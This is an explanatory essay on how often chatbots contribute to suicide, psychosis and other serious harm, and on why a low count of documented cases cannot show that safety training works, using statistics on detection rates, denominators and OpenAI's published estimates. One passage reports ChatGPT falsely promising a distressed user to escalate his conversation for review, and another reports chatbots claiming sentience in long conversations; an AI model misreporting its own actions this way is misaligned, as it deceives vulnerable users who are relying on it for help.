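# How often chatbots do serious harm, and whether few documented cases show that safety works

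## The argument from rare harm and the terms it needs

A chatbot is a computer program that holds a conversation in ordinary language. OpenAI released the best known, ChatGPT, in November 2022. Like its rivals, it runs on a large language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text how to continue what a user types. People ask chatbots for recipes, explanations of the law and help with emails. Some also tell them about hearing voices or wanting to die. Some of these people have later killed themselves, hurt someone else or lost touch with reality, and journalists, courts and the users' relatives have asked what part the chatbot played.

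Next to the amount of use, the number of publicly known cases looks minute. It is tempting to find this reassuring, and the reasoning runs like this:

1. People hold billions of conversations with chatbots every week.
2. Public sources link few serious harms to those conversations.
3. So the rate of serious harm per conversation is tiny.
4. So the safety training that developers give their models works.

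The full argument is a reconstruction from pieces that various people have put forward for their own purposes, and at least one of those people would reject the conclusion.

### Who has said which part

The phrase "extremely rare" comes from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), an October post about an update to the company's default model. OpenAI applied it to conversations that raise safety concerns, such as those involving psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking. The claim is therefore about risk signals, meaning signs in a conversation that a user may be in danger. The post gives no figure for how many of those users came to harm. Conversations that are rare in percentage terms can also involve many people. eWeek's *OpenAI Updates ChatGPT to Better Respond to Mental Health Crises* converted the company's percentages into roughly 1.2 million people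 a week talking to ChatGPT about suicide.

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) draws a similar contrast between "hundreds of millions of safe interactions" every day and "much rarer cases" that need caution. The post does not explain how the company knows those interactions were safe. Presumably nothing in them triggered a warning, which is weaker evidence of safety than knowing that nothing bad happened afterwards.

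In January 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded to a post on X, shared by Elon Musk, that linked ChatGPT to nine deaths. According to TechRadar's *It is genuinely hard; we need to protect vulnerable users* (2026), Altman replied that "almost a billion people" were using ChatGPT and that the mental health of some might be very fragile. The remark reads more naturally as a point about the background rate, which is how often an outcome would occur among the same people without chatbots, than as a claim about deaths per user, which Altman did not calculate. With that many users, some will be in crisis whatever the product does. Altman also called the task of protecting them "genuinely hard", which suggests he did not consider the problem solved.

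The psychiatrist Thomas Insel, who directed the US National Institute of Mental Health until 2015, makes the background point more carefully in *Chatbot Safety* (2026). He writes that at this scale nobody should be surprised that some users die by suicide, since people in outpatient therapy do too. For him, the important question is whether chatbots make things better or worse, which a count of deaths cannot settle.

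*Stories of AI turning users delusional don't make sense* (Masley, 2025) gives the fullest version of the scale argument, with numbers. The blogger Andy Masley starts from about a billion weekly chatbot users. Masley guesses that 1 person in 444 is highly prone to religious delusions, based on the worldwide numbers of people with schizophrenia and bipolar disorder and the share of them who have such delusions. That would put about 2.25 million highly prone people among the weekly users. Masley compares this with perhaps 10,000 people who believe that a chatbot is God, a number taken loosely from a headline. That is 1 user in 100,000, a rate that Masley thinks needs no explanation.

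Masley says the figures are very rough. Even exact figures would show only that existing illness is common enough to account for the cases, not that it does. Masley also doesn't credit safety training with anything, and argues against more safeguards on the ground that adults should be free to use the product as they like.

Two other pieces supply what is missing. *Chatbots Lead Users Into Rabbit Holes*, an item in the newsletter of the education company DeepLearning.AI, says that AI psychosis (the press's name for delusions that develop around chatbot use) "has affected very few people as far as anyone knows". The last five words are important because they limit the claim to known cases. Techdirt's *We Need A More Serious Discussion About Suicide And AI Chatbots*, a reply to a television segment by the comedian John Oliver, comes closest to the final step. It argues that if the companies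 were as indifferent as Oliver implied, their models would have improved very little, whereas today's models have "significantly improved".

### Safety training and the stronger version

Developers make a model in two stages. First it learns to predict text, which gives it fluency but no particular standards of conduct. In the second stage, called post-training, people write the answers they would like to see or rate the model's answers, and further training makes the preferred kind more likely. Safety training is the part of post-training that deals with dangerous situations. For its October 2025 update, OpenAI wrote detailed guides to good and bad replies in conversations about suicide, psychosis, mania and emotional dependence on the chatbot. Clinicians wrote ideal answers and rated the model's actual ones. OpenAI then used the guides to train the model and to score it.

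A low rate of harm does not by itself show why harm is rare. The stronger version of the argument adds that newer models fail less often than older ones on the same kinds of conversation. If so, training has changed something that plausibly matters, and that change may explain the low count.

There is evidence for the comparison. OpenAI had psychiatrists and psychologists review more than 1,800 replies to serious mental health situations, from the new GPT-5 model and older ones. They looked for undesired responses, meaning replies that fall short of a standard set by a developer or a panel of clinicians. In difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, GPT-5 gave 52% fewer undesired responses than its predecessor, GPT-4o. The drop was 39% for psychosis, mania and similar states, and 42% for emotional dependence. The clinicians agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time, so the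 standard is somewhat imprecise, but hardly enough to produce differences this large.

Later tests covered a harder case, in which the warning signs appear in one conversation and the dangerous request in another. OpenAI reported that safe responses from GPT-5.5 Instant, the default model in May 2026, improved by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 52% in cases of danger to others.

This is much better evidence than the bare count because it compares models on the same kind of conversation. But it only measures replies, and halving the bad replies in a set of hard test conversations may not halve the deaths. The bad replies that remain may matter most, or the wording of any single reply may matter less than the weeks of isolation around it. BMJ's *LLMs and mental health* (2025), a blog post by ethicists, discusses the same percentages and calls the approach behind them "not enough".

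### How much people use chatbots, and for what

The premise about volume is well supported. ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users in August 2025, according to Newsio's *OpenAI's ChatGPT to hit 700 million weekly users* (2025), and 900 million in February 2026, according to CTV News' *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users*. By late September 2026, Altman put the figure at 1.2 billion, according to Rocha's *1,2 mil milhões de pessoas usam o ChatGPT todas as semanas* (2026).

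The 1.2 billion figure may count some people more than once. Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* (2026) cites a footnote in *How People Use ChatGPT*, a 2025 study by OpenAI and academic researchers. The researchers counted logged-in users by account and everyone else by browser cookie, so someone who had two accounts, or who used a phone and a laptop without logging in, could be counted twice. It is unclear whether OpenAI still counts this way. If it does, any rate of harm per person based on this figure is too low.

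Public totals for messages are older. Newsio's report gave more than 3 billion a day across all versions of ChatGPT in August 2025. The 2025 study, which covered only consumer plans, found about 2.5 billion a day, or 18 billion a week, according to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Study*. That is about 26 messages per user per week. At that rate, 1.2 billion users would now send about 31 billion a week. The true number could be higher, because people who stay tend to write more. In OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026), users sent 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than at the start.

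All these totals count messages, so converting them to conversations requires a guess about how many messages a conversation contains. At ten messages each, 31 billion messages make about 3 billion conversations. The estimate of "billions of conversations a week" is therefore probably right for ChatGPT alone.

Most of this use is mundane. In the 2025 study, practical guidance, looking things up and writing made up about 77% of it. More than 70% was unrelated to work, and self-expression was a relatively small share, according to the researchers quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI just revealed what people really use ChatGPT for*. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that the same three uses still led in August 2026, although making and handling images and other media had risen to 7.8% of messages.

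The researchers also sorted messages by what the user wanted. United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* gives the split as 49% asking, 40% doing (having the chatbot produce something) and 11% expressing. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), which continues the series, defines expressing as sharing views or feelings without seeking any information or action. That includes a cheerful remark about the weather, while a desperate person's question counts as asking, along with routine factual questions. The 11% is therefore not a measure of how many messages are risky.

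### What counts as harm, and per what

From here on, "serious harm" means death, attempted suicide, serious self-harm, a psychotic or manic episode, hospital admission, or violence against others. It excludes bad advice that nobody acts on, and it excludes dependence on a chatbot unless the dependence leads to one of these outcomes. A "documented harm" is a serious harm that a court filing, news report, medical publication or incident database links to a chatbot. An incident database is a public collection of reported AI harms, mostly drawn from news stories. The argument uses the number of documented harms to support a claim about serious harms, but the two numbers could be far apart.

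A rate also needs a denominator. Here that is exposure, the amount of use in which a given harm could occur. Four units are in common use, and the choice among them greatly changes how frequent a harm appears. A message is one thing a user types. A conversation is a thread of messages and replies, which may last two minutes or several weeks. A user is a person, or strictly an account, active in some period, usually a week. A user-year is one person followed for twelve months, and it is the closest of the four to how medicine reports rates of illness.

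Suppose, for illustration, that public sources documented 100 serious harms in a year of use at the mid-2025 level. That is about one per 9 billion messages, one per 940 million conversations if each has ten messages, or one per 7 million users per year if there are 700 million users. All three rates describe the same 100 harms, but the per-message rate makes harm look more than a thousand times rarer than the per-user rate does. The unit also matters in real data. OpenAI's estimate of possible psychosis or mania is seven times as high per weekly user as per message.

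A weekly figure cannot be multiplied by 52 to get a yearly one, because many of the same people may be counted week after week. Yearly estimates are scarce. *In Search Of AI Psychosis*, a post by the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander on Astral Codex Ten, estimates the yearly incidence of AI psychosis at between 1 in 100,000 on a strict definition and 1 in 10,000 on a loose one. Among a billion users, even these low rates would mean 10,000 to 100,000 people a year.

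### Present, contributed or caused

Attribution is a judgement of how strongly a chatbot was connected to a harm, and it has three levels. The chatbot was *present* if the person was using it in the period before the harm, but the harm would have happened in the same way without it. It *contributed* if the conversations made the harm more likely, earlier or worse, alongside other causes. It *caused* the harm if it was the main reason for the harm, which would not have happened without it.

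Disputes over particular cases often come from conflating these. Techdirt's piece stresses that the people at the centre of the current lawsuits showed warning signs before they ever used a chatbot. That is evidence against the chatbot being the sole cause. It could still have contributed, because a bad reply could trigger serious harm in a vulnerable user, someone whose age, illness, isolation or crisis makes such harm more likely.

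Joseph Pierre, a psychiatrist at the University of California, San Francisco, says in the DeepLearning.AI item that troubling cases are rare and more likely in people with earlier mental health problems. He adds that they also occur in people with none, typically after many hours of use that crowd out company, sleep and even food. It is rarely possible to tell from a single case history whether the chatbot's replies or the lost sleep caused the harm.

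People can also credit chatbots with preventing harm. Techdirt's piece mentions 30 users of the companion app Replika who said it had saved their lives. Counts of harm don't include suicides that were prevented.

### Three questions that decide the argument

Whether the count is complete depends on the detection probability, the chance that a source records a harm that occurred. For a death to become a documented harm, someone generally has to find the conversations, see a connection and tell a reporter, a lawyer or a doctor. The count is also still changing. A California court has gathered a group of mental health suits over ChatGPT into one proceeding, and the plaintiffs' lawyers have said that they will file more, according to OpenAI's *Update on mental health-related work*. The companies hold the conversations. Steven Adler, who used to lead safety projects at OpenAI, has called on them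 to disclose more, according to Santa Clara University's *About Chatbot Psychosis*.

The denominator of a harm rate should cover only use in which the harm could occur, such as conversations with people in crisis. If it covers all messages, the rate falls when a billion more people start using ChatGPT to translate menus, even though nobody is any safer. A rate per message also misses cumulative harm, which develops over many exchanges that may not look dangerous on their own.

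Safety training may not be the cause of the low figure. OpenAI also shows crisis hotlines, suggests breaks in long sessions, and moves individual sensitive messages to a different model, as Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, explained in a statement reposted by Willison (2025). When OpenAI estimated that undesired responses about suicide and self-harm had fallen by 65% in live use, it attributed the drop to the improved model and the additional safeguards together. Masley's explanation doesn't depend on the model or the safeguards. If the people who come to harm were already ill, and the chatbot makes little difference either way, the figure would have been just as low with a badly trained model.

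## What a small number of reported cases can prove

One equation links the harms that become public to the harms that happen:

K = N × r × d

The number of documented harms to expect over some period is K = N × r × d, where N is exposure, r is the true rate of serious harm per unit of exposure, and d is the probability that a harm is documented. Suppose a million people use a product in a way that could hurt them. If 1 in 10,000 of them is seriously harmed, and a tenth of those harms are publicly documented, K is 10.

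*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) separates the same three factors and warns that a change in any of them can shift the raw count in an incident database. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) applies the split to chatbots and self-harm. It describes detection as a six-stage funnel, from someone noticing the harm to a database accepting the report as an incident. If half the remaining cases were lost at each stage, fewer than 2% would end up in the database.

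### Why the count does not reveal the rate

Dividing the number of documented harms by the number of users gives the true rate of harm multiplied by the chance that a harm is documented, so the true rate can't be worked out without knowing that chance. Ten documented harms among ten million users could mean a true rate of one in a million if every harm is documented, or one in 10,000 if only 1% are.

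Collecting more counts of reported cases doesn't separate how often harm happens from how often people report it, as Bradshaw and Blei (2024) explain in *A Bayesian Model of Underreporting for Sexual Assault on College Campuses*. Statisticians usually describe counts of rare, independent events with a Poisson distribution, which gives the probability of each possible count around a known average. If the true number of events has an average of λ, and victims report each event with probability p, the reported number also follows a Poisson distribution, with an average of λp. Any two pairs of λ and p with the same product therefore predict the same distribution of reports, so more reports can't show which pair is right. Starting with no opinion about λ or p doesn't help either, because under some standard "uninformative" assumptions the expected number of true events is infinite.

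US colleges have to publish how many sexual assaults are reported to them each year. In Bradshaw and Blei's data, 42% of the yearly records were zero, including some from colleges with as many as 36,000 students. A national survey that asks people directly about crime found about 1 to 10 assaults a year per 1,000 people aged 18 to 24. At those rates, we would expect 40 to 360 assaults a year at a college with 36,000 students. Some would happen off campus and not count in the college's figures, but a zero is still much more likely to mean that assaults went unreported than that none happened. The total number of reports across all colleges also grew by nearly 50% from 2014 to 2018, while the number of students hardly changed. The statistical model suggests that assaults became more likely to be reported over the period, which may explain at least part of the rise.

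Bradshaw and Blei could separate the two factors only because they had the survey. *A Hierarchical Framework for Correcting Under-Reporting in Count Data* (2018), which uses tuberculosis data from Brazil, also requires outside information, such as a set of records known to be complete.

News-based counts of AI incidents can rarely be compared with official records, but self-driving cars allow it. California requires companies that test these cars on public roads to report every collision within ten days. Abraham and colleagues compared those reports with the AI Incident Database, which relies mainly on the news. From January 2019 to February 2025, companies reported at least one collision every month, yet the database had no incident in 54% of the months. The correlation between the two monthly counts was 0.12, where 1 would mean that they rose and fell exactly together.

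Collision reporting doesn't give us a detection probability for chatbot deaths. Many reportable collisions are presumably minor, and a death is far more likely to make the news than a minor collision. But a crashed car is visible to anyone passing by, while the conversation that preceded a suicide may be on a locked phone.

### The rule of three

When no harm has been recorded among n people, statisticians put the 95% upper bound on the risk at roughly 3/n. The rule follows from the chance that all n people escape harm, which is (1 − p)^n if each has a probability p of coming to harm. For small p this is close to e^(−np), which falls to 5% when np is about 3. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recommends this reasoning to surgeons who boast of a series of operations with no deaths. Even 300 operations without a death are compatible with a death rate of 1 in 100.

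Even if every case is detected, the upper bound on the rate of harm may be too high to be useful. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* (Hammad, Davis and Afsar, 2024) gives the example of a drug that 6,000 patients use for six months, or 3,000 person-years. If none of them develops liver failure, the upper bound is 1 in 1,000 per person-year. If the ordinary rate is 1 in 100,000, the trial has ruled out only increases of more than a hundredfold.

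If N users each face a rate of harm r, and a fraction d of cases is documented, the chance of finding no documented case is e^(−N × r × d), and the upper bound on r becomes 3/(N × d). For 800 million users and a year with no documented deaths, the bound would be about 1 in 270 million users if every death were documented, 1 in 2.7 million if 1% were, and 1 in 27,000 if 0.01% were. If d is unknown, there is no bound, because any rate is consistent with finding no documented cases if d is small enough.

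This is why *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, tells them to check how thoroughly researchers looked for harm, as well as how many patients they followed and for how long. *Missing data as data* gives an everyday example: if 99% of a town's residents say they had no burglary, burglary is probably rare, but the same answer is much less reassuring if it comes from only 10% of residents and the rest didn't respond.

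Some chatbot cases have been documented, but this changes the calculation only a little. With 20 documented deaths, the simple estimate of r is 20/(N × d), and the 95% upper bound is about 29/(N × d). Allowing for chance therefore raises the estimate by less than half, whereas uncertainty about d could change it a hundredfold.

According to Hammad and colleagues, drug regulators advise companies against estimating how common a side effect is from spontaneous reports, which doctors and patients send in unprompted, because some cases go unreported. Regulators prefer applying the rule of three to patients who have been monitored. Dividing the number of news stories about chatbots by ChatGPT's total use is close to the calculation they advise against.

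### One set of deaths, several rates

The choice of denominator can matter even more than detection. In a hypothetical case, a chatbot handles 18 billion messages a week from 800 million users, and 20 deaths a year are documented. The message and user counts are close to real figures for ChatGPT in the second half of 2025, though from different months. The number of deaths and the share of deaths that public sources document are both invented.

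At 18 billion messages a week, or 936 billion a year, 20 documented deaths come to about 1 for every 47 billion messages. If public sources document 1% of the deaths, the actual total is 2,000, or 1 for every 400,000 users. If all 2,000 occur in an at-risk group of 1.2 million people, roughly the number who OpenAI estimates show signs of suicidal planning or intent in a week, the rate in that group is 1 in 600.

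| Share of deaths documented | True deaths | Per message | Per user | Per person in a group of 1.2 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20 | 1 in 47 billion | 1 in 40 million | 1 in 60,000 |
| 10% | 200 | 1 in 4.7 billion | 1 in 4 million | 1 in 6,000 |
| 1% | 2,000 | 1 in 470 million | 1 in 400,000 | 1 in 600 |

A rate of 1 in 600 is about 78 million times higher than 1 in 47 billion. Adjusting for undetected cases raises the rate by a factor of 100, and dividing by people at risk instead of messages raises it by a further factor of about 780,000.

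As a yearly rate, 1 in 600 is too high, because the 1.2 million are the people who show these signs in a single week, and others would show them later in the year. If six million people showed them during the year, the rate would be 1 in 3,000. Some of the 2,000 people who died would never have given the chatbot any sign, which would lower the group's rate further. Some would also have died even if chatbots did not exist, so none of these figures is a rate of deaths that chatbots caused.

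### How harmless use dilutes the rate

Most messages are routine requests, which add little danger but lower the rate of harm per message. If people sent twice as many messages next year and the same number of people died, the number of deaths per message would halve.

Counting only messages that show signs of risk removes much of this effect. OpenAI estimates that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thinking, which is nine million a week at the assumed volume. If all 20 documented deaths followed such messages, the rate would be 1 in 23 million of them, or 2,000 times the rate over all messages. However, OpenAI says that a system sensitive enough to find a useful share of the risky conversations will also flag harmless ones, and each false alarm makes the rate look lower than it is.

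Counting by message also gives the most weight to the people who write most. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, obtained the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. The logs held 391,562 messages, including the chatbots' replies, or about 20,600 per person. All 19 reported harm, but counting one case per person gives a rate of about 1 in 20,600 messages. Many came to the study through a support group or had appeared in news stories, so they may be unusually heavy users even among people who come to harm.

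Whether a risk appears to have risen or fallen can depend on how it is measured. In *The Risk Game*, the psychologist Paul Slovic notes that US coal mines became much safer between 1950 and 1970 as measured by accidental deaths per ton of coal, but slightly more dangerous as measured by deaths per employee. Slovic accepts both measures. A government that needs a certain amount of coal may reasonably care about deaths per ton, while a union leader will care about deaths per miner. Similarly, a rate of harm per message might help someone compare two ways of answering the same billion questions, but it is of little use to the parents of a teenager who talks to a chatbot every night.

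### Many small risks to the same person

A rate per message can be turned into a risk per person if one assumes that each message is a separate draw in a lottery. If every message carries the same probability p of leading to harm, the chance that at least one of n messages does so is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each message carries a one-in-a-million risk, someone who sends 26 messages a week, the average for ChatGPT in mid-2025, has a yearly risk of about 1 in 740, and someone who sends 10,000 messages a year has a yearly risk of about 1 in 100.

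The formula also shows why a high success rate can mislead. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that its latest models were more than 95% reliable in a set of long conversations chosen for their difficulty. If this meant that 5% of such conversations went wrong, independently of one another, a person who had 14 of them would be more likely than not to see at least one failure.

But the draws are not independent, and p is not the same for every message. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) gives each query its own probability of producing a bad response. A small test can miss the worst ones, which will turn up once people have sent billions of queries. The paper therefore uses the highest probabilities found in a test to predict what will appear with more queries, in some cases up to a thousand times as many.

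The risk also varies from person to person. Suppose everyone sends 1,000 messages and the average risk per message is one in a million. If everyone faces the same risk, about 1 person in 1,000 comes to harm. If 1 person in 1,000 carries all the risk, at 1 in 1,000 per message, the average risk per message is still one in a million. Fewer people come to harm overall, about 1 in 1,600, but each vulnerable user has a 63% chance of being harmed.

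Earlier messages can also change the risk of later ones. Moore and colleagues found that declarations of romantic interest, and messages in which the chatbot described itself as sentient, were much more common in longer conversations. They suggest that safeguards may weaken as a conversation goes on, although such messages could also keep people talking. In 2025, OpenAI listed safeguards in long conversations as something to improve. If p rises with conversation length, short tests will underestimate it for the people who talk longest.

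The lottery comparison does not fit cumulative harm. When someone gradually stops sleeping and seeing friends over two months of nightly conversations, there may be no single message that did the damage, and so no p to measure. OpenAI acknowledged a similar problem in May 2026, writing that signs of risk can be "spread across messages, or buried within otherwise ordinary conversations".

### How far a low count should change anyone's mind

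A count of reported cases supports one explanation over another to the extent that the count is more probable under the first. The ratio of the two probabilities is called the likelihood ratio. A ratio of 10 should multiply the odds of the first explanation against the second by 10, and a ratio of 1 should leave them unchanged.

Consider the 20 documented deaths again, with three invented explanations for them:

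- *Safety works.* Untrained chatbots would have led to 2,000 deaths a year. Training reduced this to 40, and public sources document half of them.
- *Harm goes unseen.* There are 2,000 deaths a year, and public sources document 1% of them.
- *Most use was never dangerous.* There would be 40 deaths a year with or without safety training, and public sources document half of them.

Under each hypothesis, the expected number of documented deaths is 20 and the chance of exactly 20 is about 9%, so all the likelihood ratios are 1. Someone who thought "safety works" was twice as probable as "harm goes unseen" before seeing the count should still think so afterwards.

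A low count of documented cases is strong evidence against the view that chatbots cause large numbers of deaths that public sources would often document. If chatbots caused 2,000 deaths a year and public sources documented half of them, the expected count would be about 1,000, and the chance of seeing as few as 20 would be practically zero.

Reporters and lawyers are actively looking for chatbot deaths, and bereaved families often search a relative's phone, so public sources may catch at least a tenth of the cases. If so, 20 documented deaths would mean roughly 200 real ones at most, and "harm goes unseen" would be much less plausible. This argument is reasonable, but it rests on an opinion about d, the share of deaths that become public, which can't be derived from the count. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends stating such opinions openly, since it is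 "better to be candid than conservative". Even a confident opinion about d would not help to choose between "safety works" and "most use was never dangerous", because the two explanations imply the same number of deaths and the same d, and differ only in how many people would have died without the training.

### What would make a low count strong evidence

The first requirement is to know the detection probability, d. Researchers could take a random sample of suicides, find out whether each person had been confiding in a chatbot, and check how many of the cases involving a chatbot had appeared in any public source. Families, coroners or companies would have to give them access to phones and accounts. Researchers might learn more about d from a few hundred well-examined deaths than from years of further news stories.

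The second is a denominator of people at risk, followed for a stated time. Twenty deaths among a million people in crisis would mean something different from twenty deaths among a billion people of every kind.

Neither of these would show that safety training caused a low rate. That requires a comparison with a chatbot that has weaker safeguards or none. A fair comparison doesn't require knowing d, as long as d is the same for both chatbots. Suppose two versions of a chatbot each served a million similar people at risk during the same months, and public sources linked 20 deaths to the older version and 10 to the newer one. The best estimate would be that the newer version had halved the rate, whether those sources included 1% of deaths or 50%. But with numbers this small, a gap at least that wide would arise by chance about one time in ten even if the two versions were equally dangerous.

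Comparisons over time are riskier, because d can change. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), which builds an index of AI incidents for insurers, describes two opposing effects on the AI Incident Database. Public interest in AI brings in more reports, while growing familiarity makes each incident less newsworthy. The second effect is probably much stronger, according to the paper. If so, a newer model could have fewer documented harms per user simply because journalists report a smaller share of incidents.

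Some kinds of harm are also more likely to be detected than others. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, notes that incident records are skewed towards sudden and legally visible events and away from harm that builds up slowly. A safeguard that prevented only the sudden cases would therefore reduce the number of recorded incidents proportionally more than it reduced the harm.

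Mengesha and colleagues tried to compare chatbots' failure rates over time. They estimated how many conversations people in the United States had with chatbots while seeking support about suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and in how many of these the chatbot encouraged such thoughts or failed to discourage them. They estimated about 4 million conversations with 2.4 million failures in 2024, and 12 million conversations with 4 million failures in 2025. The failure rate thus fell from 60% to about 33%, while the number of failures rose by two thirds. They classify the trend as "mitigating", meaning that use is growing but becoming safer, though after allowing for error they give that label a probability of only 59%.

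OpenAI measured these failure rates on deliberately difficult conversations, which it says are not representative of ordinary traffic, so the true shares of bad replies were probably lower in both years. The direction of change may still be right if the improvement on hard cases carried over to ordinary ones. But this is an estimate of bad replies, and estimating deaths or hospital admissions would also require knowing how often a bad reply leads to one.

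## Company measurements of live conversations

The companies that run chatbots can study millions of conversations, including those of people who may never have told anyone else what they were going through. OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, have both published estimates of how often worrying conversations occur in live use. These estimates capture much that documented cases miss, but they measure risk signals and replies, not what happens to people after the conversation ends.

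### OpenAI's October 2025 estimates

OpenAI estimated how often three kinds of risk signal appear among ChatGPT's weekly users and in their messages. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* converted the shares of users into numbers of people, using the 800 million weekly users ChatGPT had at the time. The message counts in the table assume 18 billion messages a week, the volume in mid-2025.

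| Risk signal | Share of weekly users | People per week | Share of messages | Messages per week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% | 1.8 million |
| Suicidal planning, intent or thoughts | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% | 9 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% | 5.4 million |

The rows overlap because some users show more than one kind of sign. In the suicide row, OpenAI counted users only if their conversations contained explicit signs of planning or intent, but its message count also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts without a plan. The number of people who express suicidal thoughts in any form is therefore probably higher than 1.2 million. It is also unclear whether the 0.07% includes isolated delusions, such as when a user is convinced they have made a world-changing discovery. In its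 guide, OpenAI treats these as a less severe signal than psychosis.

These are risk signals, not serious harms. Someone who types that they have a suicide plan may phone a friend that evening instead of acting on it, and some signals don't concern the user. Anthropic's detector for Claude is designed to pick up even fiction about suicide and questions about how to help a friend, because it is used to show a banner with crisis lines. An unnecessary banner does little harm, so it makes sense to flag conversations broadly, but the number of banners would be a poor estimate of the number of people in danger.

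Detectors also can't count users who have suicidal thoughts but never type them into ChatGPT, and there are presumably many of them. Platformer cites a figure from the National Alliance on Mental Illness, an American charity, that 12.6% of Americans aged 18 to 25 had serious thoughts of suicide in 2024. That is a yearly figure for one age group in one country, so it isn't directly comparable with OpenAI's 0.15% a week.

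Platformer hoped that OpenAI would release updated data within six months to a year. More than a year later, people still use the October 2025 figures. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) announced tests with simulated long conversations, but neither it nor the company's May post gave new estimates of prevalence. In October 2026, OpenAI released its first report on how teenagers use ChatGPT, according to *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026).

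Google, Meta, Microsoft and Character.AI, which lets people chat with invented characters, do not appear to have published anything comparable. This is a large gap, since Google claims more than 750 million active users for its Gemini chatbot (Mills Rodrigo, 2026, *We Need to Know More About How AI is Affecting Mental Health*). The silence also creates a bad incentive, because OpenAI's disclosure produced headlines about a million users talking to ChatGPT about suicide, while companies that published nothing gave reporters no such number.

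### False alarms and missed cases

Counting something this rare is difficult because even a fairly accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms. OpenAI estimates that 1 message in 10,000 contains a real sign of psychosis or mania. Suppose a detector catches 90% of these messages and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others (both rates are invented). Out of a million messages, 100 would contain a real sign, and the detector would flag 90 of them, along with about 1,000 of the other 999,900. Only about 8% of the 1,090 flags would be right, and a company that reported its raw flags would overstate the true number roughly elevenfold.

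If the company knows its detector's error rates, it can correct for them. Let q be the share of messages that the detector flags, s the share of real cases that it catches, and f the share of harmless messages that it wrongly flags. The true share p is then:

p = (q − f) / (s − f)

In the example, the formula gives the right answer of 1 in 10,000. But if the company believes that f is 0.09% when it is really 0.1%, the formula gives 2.1 in 10,000, and if it believes that f is 0.11%, the answer is negative. Even checking 100,000 harmless messages by hand might not measure f precisely enough, since it would find about 100 false flags, give or take 10, which is an error of the same size. OpenAI presumably had this kind of problem in mind when it warned that small differences in measurement can greatly change its numbers.

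Reading a sample of the flagged messages takes much less work. Reviewers who read 1,000 of them would find that about 80 were flagged correctly, and the company could scale down its count to match. Missed cases are harder to estimate. The detector in the example misses 10 messages per million, and these are among nearly 999,000 that it didn't flag, so a reviewer would have to read about 100,000 unflagged messages to expect to find one. A company can therefore remove most false alarms from its estimate with moderate effort, but it may never find out how many cases it missed.

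OpenAI has not said whether it corrected its percentages for detector errors, and it published no error rates with them. If 0.01% is the raw share of messages flagged for psychosis or mania, its detector must wrongly flag a far smaller share of messages than the detector in the example, because false flags can't make up more than 0.01% of messages.

False alarms can also make a trend look smaller than it is. If the real cases in the example doubled from 100 to 200 per million messages, the raw flags would rise only 8%, from 1,090 to 1,180. So a company that uses the same detector every month may get the direction of a change right but badly underestimate its size.

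Outside testing has found some missed cases, but in alerts to parents rather than in the detector behind the 2025 estimates. OpenAI launched a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August 2026 and promised to notify parents about dangerous conversations. The Youth AI Safety Institute, the research arm of the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, tested it. According to the institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026), testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent, and no alerts arrived. Fowler (2026), in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, describes a tester who posed as a 13-year-old and talked about self-harm for 15 minutes without triggering an alert. Other conversations lasted half an hour or an hour and also triggered none.

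ChatGPT sent parents two alerts in a test of 450 prompts about teen safety, according to Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026). OpenAI disputed the findings and defended how it links accounts. When no alert arrives, the software may have missed the danger, OpenAI may have detected it and decided against an alert, or the alert may have failed on the way. Neither parents nor researchers can tell which happened. Before these tests, the Youth AI Safety Institute had noted that OpenAI had not disclosed what share of alerts fail.

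Software can also detect a problem without anyone acting on it. Steven Adler, the former OpenAI safety lead, obtained the full ChatGPT transcripts of Allan Brooks, who spent nearly a month in 2025 believing that the fate of the world depended on him. In *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, Adler (2025) found that OpenAI's own safety tools repeatedly flag ChatGPT's messages to Brooks, though that doesn't establish that OpenAI was running those tools on the account at the time. When Brooks finally asked to report what had happened, ChatGPT falsely promised to escalate the conversation for internal review. Even when a conversation really is flagged, it may be a long time before anyone reads it. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that goes through millions of messages and can't keep up.

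### How often the replies fall short

The October 2025 post gives three measures of how much the new version of GPT-5 reduced undesired responses: an estimate from live use, an automated test and the clinicians' ratings. The automated test gives the share of satisfactory responses, so the table converts its scores into a fall in unsatisfactory ones.

| Subject | Live use | Automated test (scores before and after) | Clinicians' ratings |
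|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar states | 65% fewer | 89% fewer (27% to 92%) | 39% fewer |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% fewer | 61% fewer (77% to 91%) | 52% fewer |
| Emotional attachment | 80% fewer | 94% fewer (50% to 97%) | 42% fewer |

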